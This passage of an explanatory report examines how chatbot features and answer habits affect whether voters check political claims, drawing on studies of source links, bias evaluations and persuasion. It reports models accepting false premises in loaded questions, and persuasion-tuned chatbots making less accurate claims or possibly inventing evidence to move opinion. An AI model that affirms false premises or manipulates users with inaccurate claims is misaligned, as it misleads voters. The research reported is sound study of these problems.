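Participants saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore a warning that appears under every answer. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning about political bias made people discount ChatGPT even when it reported what most economists think.

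### Prompts that make users answer first

All of Bo's participants answered each question before they saw the advice. This technique, called *cognitive forcing*, is meant to make people look at the chatbot's answer more critically by having them work out their own first. Because everyone did it, the results can't show whether it helped. It was not enough by itself, since people who saw advice with no added feature dropped their own answer for wrong advice 56% of the time.

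The order in which people see a chatbot's answer and other sources may matter. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 87% of participants used at least one of the available checking tools. They mainly looked for agreement between sources, and because they had read the chatbot's answer first, they compared everything else with it. Some of those who trusted chatbots most checked only by asking the same chatbot again.

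Asking users to answer a political question before they see the chatbot's answer could backfire. A voter who has just typed that immigration lowers wages may reject a correct answer to defend her position. Asking her to guess a figure, such as the number of foreign-born workers, would probably be less risky than asking for her view.

An interface can also suggest what to ask next. In a small preliminary study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then showed them examples of follow-up messages, such as a request for sources or a statement that the answer was wrong. Participants got sources in 17 of 48 tasks before seeing the examples and in 30 of 47 after. But they changed their answers in only three tasks, each time from wrong to right.

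### The features compared

The table gives each percentage alongside the figure for people who saw the same answer or advice without the feature. The figures for highlighted words, the general reminder and the withheld answer come from the logic questions.

| Feature | Cost to the user | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Tested on political claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | 11 to 30 seconds per question | 32%, up from 22% | 27%, down from 33% | No |
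| Passages beside an explanation | Perhaps a minute or two per claim | 43%, up from 35% (could be chance) | 13%, unchanged | No |
| Confidence score | Almost none | More if the score is low, fewer if it is high | The same | Only on fact-checkers' claims, some of them political |
| Highlighted words | Noticeably longer reading | 62%, up from 44% | 48%, up from 34% (could be chance) | No |
| General reminder | Almost none | 56%, up from 44% | 29%, down from 34% (could be chance) | No |
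| Final answer withheld | Up to nearly twice as long on the advice | 63%, up from 44% | 42%, up from 34% (could be chance) | No |
| Answering first | The time it takes to think of an answer | Unknown | Unknown | Judges did so in the COVID-19 debates, but there was no comparison group |

The rows come from different tasks, so their percentages aren't comparable. In principle, though, links and passages have an advantage over the other features, because people can check the answer against them. A score or highlight only indicates how suspicious to be, and it helps only as far as it is accurate.

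None of these experiments tested a feature on a claim like the one about immigration and wages, which voters may well want to be true or false. Kim's participants had no reason to care how many South Americans live in Brazil. The nearest evidence comes from Ding and colleagues, whose participants chose their own questions and trusted answers to political questions more than answers to other questions. The researchers suspect that people phrase political questions to fit what they already believe and then like the reply. If so, people may open links least often when they agree with the answer.

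## Which chatbot behaviours help people check

Links and warnings only help with what an answer contains. If a chatbot writes that immigration "has been good for workers", a voter can't tell what to look up, because the phrase combines a measurement, an estimate of cause and effect, and a judgement about whose gains count. Five habits in how a chatbot words its answers and chooses what to include could make checking easier. The examples below are all about the Mariel boatlift and wages in Miami. Apart from one invented news site, they use the findings of Card, Borjas and others in their debate.

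### Separating facts, judgements and values

A voter asks whether the boatlift lowered wages in Miami. A chatbot could answer:

> The boatlift enlarged Miami's labour force by 7% or 8%. Economists disagree about how that affected wages. David Card found virtually no effect on less-skilled workers. George Borjas found that pay for workers without a high-school diploma fell by 10% to 30% but recovered by 1990. Whether a temporary loss for that group would outweigh gains for others depends on your values.

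The voter can't assess whether pay fell by 10%, but she can open Borjas's paper and check whether he says so. In Goldman's terms, naming the person who holds a view replaces an esoteric statement with an exoteric one. She verifies only the weaker claim that a respected economist reached this conclusion.

*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) lists five forms of bias, including presenting a political opinion as the model's own without attributing it to anyone. This was one of the three most common forms when OpenAI's models did show bias.

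OpenAI graded answers and didn't study readers, so its evaluation can't show that attribution leads anyone to check. The closest evidence on readers is an experiment by Si and colleagues, in which seeing arguments for and against a claim made people accept fewer of ChatGPT's mistakes but reject more of its correct answers. ChatGPT wrote both arguments, so readers could judge only the wording, not the record of a person making the argument.

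### Correcting a false premise

People sometimes build a false belief into a question. They are unlikely to check it, because they don't think of it as part of the answer. Suppose the voter asks why Miami's workers never recovered from the boatlift. A helpful answer would begin with the mistake:

> Their wages did recover. George Borjas, who found the largest losses, also found that those losses had disappeared by 1990. David Card found virtually no loss.

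If the chatbot listed reasons for the lasting damage instead, the voter would come away surer of something false.

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested how often language models push back on loaded questions that misstate a political party's position. They drew on the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German website where people compare their views with those of the parties. Before the 2024 European election, the parties told the site whether they agreed with 38 statements. The researchers used four parties' answers to write 882 loaded questions. One asked whether voters resented the far-right AfD's opposition to permanent border controls, which the AfD in fact supports. A Llama model replied that many voters were angry about it.

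Each of three models answered every question three times, and human annotators sorted the replies. The researchers also asked about the same positions directly, once phrased so that the right answer was yes and once so that it was no. The table shows percentages of replies.

| Model | Accepted the false premise | Unclear | Rejected it | Direct questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.4 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 76.5 |
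| Llama-3-8B | 31.3 | 48.1 | 20.7 | 51.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1 | 25.5 | 10.4 | 61.6 |

The Llama model's main problem was that it lacked the facts, since guessing would get half of the direct questions right. GPT-4o often had the facts but didn't use them. Even when it had answered all six direct questions about a position correctly, it rejected the false premise in all three replies only 53% of the time.

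In a study by Lachenmaier and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 89.5% of direct questions correctly when the right answer was yes, but only 63.6% when it was no. A "no" was therefore better evidence than a "yes". If a statement is as likely to be true as false, a "yes" makes it 71% likely to be true and a "no" makes it 86% likely to be false, assuming every wrong answer was the opposite of the right one. Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this tendency to say yes to the way people avoid contradicting each other to save face. A voter can probably avoid much of this problem by asking what a party's position is, without suggesting an answer.

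GPT-4o rejected false premises about the AfD more readily than those about other parties, even where its direct answers had been poor. Lachenmaier and colleagues couldn't tell whether this reflects a bias against the party or a habit, learned from human conversation, of challenging controversial subjects.

These models date from 2024 and two of them are small, so current chatbots probably do better. The chatbots that NPR and NewsGuard tested in July 2026 usually debunked false stories. But NewsGuard had already fact-checked those stories, whereas few people write about a party's exact position on border controls.

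### Weighing sources that conflict

A chatbot that searches the web will often find pages that contradict each other. Users can check how it chose between them only if it tells them:

> David Card estimates that Miami's labour force grew by 7%, and George Borjas estimates 8%. One news site reports 20%. Borjas gives roughly that figure for workers without a high-school diploma, so the site seems to have applied it to everyone. I have relied on the two papers.

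Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, propose three principles for what a model should do when a source contradicts it:

1. It should change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one.
2. It should change its answer more when the source's claim is closer to the truth than its own answer was.
3. If its own answer was right, it should keep it.

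Researchers asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. After each answer, they told the model that a particular news site gave another figure, and asked what it thought now. The site's figure was either the true one or a third, half, double or triple the true one. The 132 news sites varied separately in reliability and popularity.

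For the second principle, the researchers measured how much a model would gain by adopting the claim:

improvement = |first answer − truth| − |claim − truth|

If the true figure is 20%, the model's first estimate is 30% and the site's figure is 40%, the improvement from adopting the site's figure is 10 − 20 = −10 points, so the model should barely change its estimate. If the site's figure is 20%, the improvement is 10 points, and the model should change its estimate a lot.

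The models did badly on the first principle. When two sites made equally accurate claims about the same question, the more reliable site had the larger effect on a model's answer only 51% or 52% of the time. A site's popularity affected the models about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were tiny. Larger and newer models did no better on this principle, but they did improve on the other two. GPT-5, the best of them, kept 92% of its correct answers when a source contradicted them, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

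Across all the trials, models that started with a wrong answer and changed it moved away from the truth slightly more often (22.1% of trials) than towards it (21.3%). The researchers had deliberately made most of the claims false, and most pages retrieved in real use are presumably more accurate. They also described a source to the models in one sentence instead of running a search, but the results hardly changed when they told two of the models that a web search had confirmed the source's figure.

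Part of the problem is that models don't apply what they can work out about sources. When the researchers asked them to rate each site's reliability, the ratings correlated moderately (0.41) with a combination of published ratings. Rating the site first made the models give more weight to reliability, but the correlation between a site's reliability and how far the site shifted their answers was still only 0.09. A voter could therefore ask a chatbot how reliable each of its sources is and why, then weigh them herself. She may not accept the published ratings, though, since political groups disagree about which news sites deserve trust.

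Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked 299 American chatbot users, matched to the population by age and sex, what they thought of the three principles. More than half endorsed each one, and more than half said they would trust a chatbot less and use it less if it broke them. But users rarely see the pages a chatbot has weighed, so they would seldom know if it had broken a principle.

### Expressing uncertainty that matches accuracy

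A chatbot can tell users where to spend their time by stating what it is unsure about:

> Both papers give the growth of the labour force, so I'm confident about that. I'm not confident about the effect on wages, because the estimates depend on whom the economists counted. I found no survey of economists about the boatlift, so I can't tell you which view most of them hold.

This avoids the ambiguity of a label such as "85% confident". The voter can also check the last sentence, because a single survey would prove it incomplete.

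Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 14 are wrong. It expresses doubt about 20 answers, including 10 of the wrong ones. A user who checks only those 20 does a fifth of the work of checking them all and comes across 10 of the 14 mistakes. If the chatbot had expressed doubt about 20 answers at random, she would have come across about three. If it had expressed doubt about every answer, its doubts would not have helped her choose which ones to check.

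In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version includes the principle that models should be truthful about what they are uncertain about.

The German study suggests that models in 2024 were far from reliably admitting ignorance. Lachenmaier and colleagues counted such an admission as a good reply to a loaded question. But GPT-4o accepted the false premise in all three replies 41% of the time where it had answered only two or three of the six direct questions correctly, which is no better than guessing. Early ChatGPT had the opposite fault as a fact-checker and cast doubt on many true headlines.

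Users also can't be relied on to doubt an answer when the chatbot expresses no doubt. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite research by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) suggesting that people tend to trust chatbots' answers too much.

### Treating opposing views even-handedly

A voter can look up a figure that a chatbot gets wrong, but she may never learn about an argument that it leaves out. An even-handed answer gives her each side's best reply:

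> Giovanni Peri and Vasil Yasenov found no significant fall in wages and think Borjas's samples were too small. Borjas replies that their data included teenagers who were still at school. The Cato Institute, which favours more immigration, stresses that native-born men with a high-school education or less gained overall, while the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours less, stresses how far dropouts' wages fell.

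Developers say they want answers like this. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic asks Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms where possible, and describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise. It also wants Claude to represent several perspectives where people lack "empirical or moral consensus". That condition keeps a chatbot from giving Anderson's denier of evolution equal space with a palaeontologist. But somebody has to decide when a consensus exists, and in politics people often disagree about that too.

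#### How the developers measure it

OpenAI's evaluation used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each topic ranging from angry liberal to angry conservative. Another OpenAI model graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. The o3 model had the worst score, 0.138, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than earlier models. Bias was small on neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate on emotional ones, especially angry liberal ones.

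OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies to real users showed signs of political bias. But most replies to users have nothing to do with politics. If one reply in a hundred were about politics, up to 1% of political replies could show bias and the estimate would still hold. The evaluation left out web search, so it didn't cover how ChatGPT chooses sources.

Anthropic gave chatbots pairs of requests, such as arguing for a Democratic healthcare policy and arguing for a Republican one. An AI grader judged whether the two replies were equally detailed, engaged and well supported. Across 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

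The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, but GPT-5 agreed with its even-handedness judgements 92% of the time. Human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The two AI graders differed over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of replies as even-handed when one was polite but didn't do what the user had asked. Anthropic also ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts (the standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot before each conversation) and GPT-5 and Gemini without any. It says such prompts can noticeably affect the scores.

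Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the company highlighted its neutrality while the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI".

A high even-handedness score on paired requests may do little to help voters check claims, because each voter sees only one reply. A chatbot that writes equally strong essays for both sides is even-handed overall, but each reader gets a one-sided essay. Anthropic separately measured the share of replies that acknowledged opposing views, which was much lower than the even-handedness scores, at 46% for Opus 4.1, 35% for Sonnet 4.5 and 34% for Grok 4. Many of the requests asked for one side, such as a persuasive essay, so leaving out opposing views was not always a failure. But these shares are closer than the scores to what a single reader sees.

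#### OpenAI's 2026 rules

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a version with five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) explains that the model should normally approach questions objectively but may take a side when asked. Newsroom America adds that the model shouldn't assume a user wants a particular slant just because the user seems likely to welcome it. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully meet the new standard.

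Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the spec's rules are much the same as before. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. A difficult case would be a voter's question where one side has somewhat better evidence and the chatbot must decide how much space to give the other.

Developers who build products on a company's models can also ask for a particular slant, so a chatbot on a campaign's website may take the candidate's side even if it runs on the same model as ChatGPT or Claude. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity, but users can't confirm this from the answers they get. Anthropic publishes the system prompt for its Claude app, so outsiders can at least read those instructions.

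#### Whether neutrality is possible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that no developer can make a fully neutral chatbot, because a chatbot can't discuss a political topic without taking some position, and staying silent can also help one side. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutral procedures, aims and effects and thought that neutral effects were impossible. For example, a voter who is sure that the boatlift ruined Miami's workers will probably become less sure after reading the balanced answer above, and this helps people who favour immigration.

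*Embracing Contradiction* argues, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, that neutrality comes in degrees. It describes how Fisher and colleagues turned this idea into eight techniques and tested them on nine models with 7,314 political queries. Some techniques shape a single answer, for example by refusing to give one, presenting several reasonable views or being open about a bias. Others apply to a whole system, or to a market of chatbots with different leanings. Refusal scored 100% for safety but poorly for usefulness. Presenting several reasonable views was fair but could overwhelm people with information.

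The argument that no answer can affect both sides equally only slightly weakens the case for even-handed answers as an aid to checking. To check an answer, a voter needs to know which choices shaped it, such as whether the wage figures cover all workers or only dropouts, and who would have chosen differently. An answer can include this information even if it affects one side more than the other.

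An even-handed tone alone could make users less likely to notice errors. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that a simple prompt leads many models to take a more neutral stance, which more users trust. Several of the earlier experiments suggest that people check less when they trust more.

### When the chatbot sets out to persuade

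Companies ask their own chatbots not to push political views, but other people can instruct the same models to do so. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models. The models tried to persuade them to adopt a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

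Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on average. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, or 27% more, and worked better than storytelling or appeals to a person's moral values. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Further training for persuasiveness raised the effect by as much as 51%. In one form of this training, the system produced at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one that another model predicted would change the person's mind most.

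Hackenburg and colleagues then used AI models and professional fact-checkers to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. Methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The chatbots may have run out of good evidence for their assigned position and used bad evidence instead. Choosing replies by how much they change minds also does not favour true replies over false ones.

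When instructed to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. If each claim took a minute to check, a voter would need about 25 minutes, whereas the average conversation in the experiments lasted nine.

Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later. AI may also be more persuasive than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI was more persuasive than the experts.

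### When the chatbot corrects a false belief

Other researchers have used the same ability to make people's beliefs more accurate. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that conversations with a chatbot greatly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction lasted. The economics conversations that DiGiuseppe and Robison studied had a similar effect.

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested whether this requires a conversation. Just before the 2024 US election, they recruited 5,432 registered voters and assigned about 90% to a chatbot and the rest to an article. GPT-4o wrote the articles, and the chatbot drew on the same text plus facts from a federal security agency. Some people received material refuting rumours about noncitizen voting or outdated voter rolls, and others received material on an unrelated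 topic, such as making a plan to vote.

Everyone then read two real articles that spread the rumours, and rated how much they agreed with them from 0 to 10. People who had received the refutation agreed less than the others, by 0.32 points straight away and by 0.20 points about a week later. The immediate effect was in the same direction for Democrats, independents and Republicans. Confidence in the national election rose by 0.16 points at first, but after the election the researchers could no longer detect a difference.

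Articles worked about as well as the chatbot against rumours, but the article group had only 624 people. If uncertainty shrinks with sample size in the usual way, the experiment could measure an article's effect only to within about 0.3 points, which is as large as the overall effect. The experiment could therefore have missed a considerable difference between the two formats.

Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. One likely reason is that their conversations could introduce new facts, whereas Linegar and colleagues kept the content of the two formats closely matched.

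### Why both happen

Both sets of results would make sense if people respond to evidence without checking it. They would then move towards whatever a chatbot's claims seem to support, whether those claims are accurate information about elections or a mix of true and false statements for a position the chatbot was assigned to argue.

In Hackenburg's experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The count included both true and false claims. If the same relationship held within a single conversation, a chatbot that made ten accurate claims could gain about three more points by adding ten invented ones.

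Linegar and colleagues also found that people who had read a refutation of one set of rumours agreed less with the other set, by about half a point, although the refutation hadn't dealt with those. This may reflect a broader resistance to misinformation, as the researchers believe, but these people can't have been weighing evidence about the other rumours, because the refutation contained hardly any.

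The chatbots that He and colleagues tested raised trust in true headlines more easily than in false ones, so people aren't entirely indifferent to the truth. Evidence may be easier to find for true claims, which would give a truthful chatbot more of it to offer. But this does little to protect the voter if she knows nothing about the boatlift and the chatbot is free to make things up.

Users can protect themselves without checking every claim. If 10 of a chatbot's 25 claims are false, three claims picked at random will include at least one false one about 80% of the time. If only 2 claims in 20 are false, the chance falls to 28%, so finding no errors in three claims doesn't rule out a few elsewhere. It is safer for users to pick the claims themselves, because a chatbot that is trying to persuade them may put its best-supported claims first. Checking a sample works for figures and quotations,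 but not for causal estimates.
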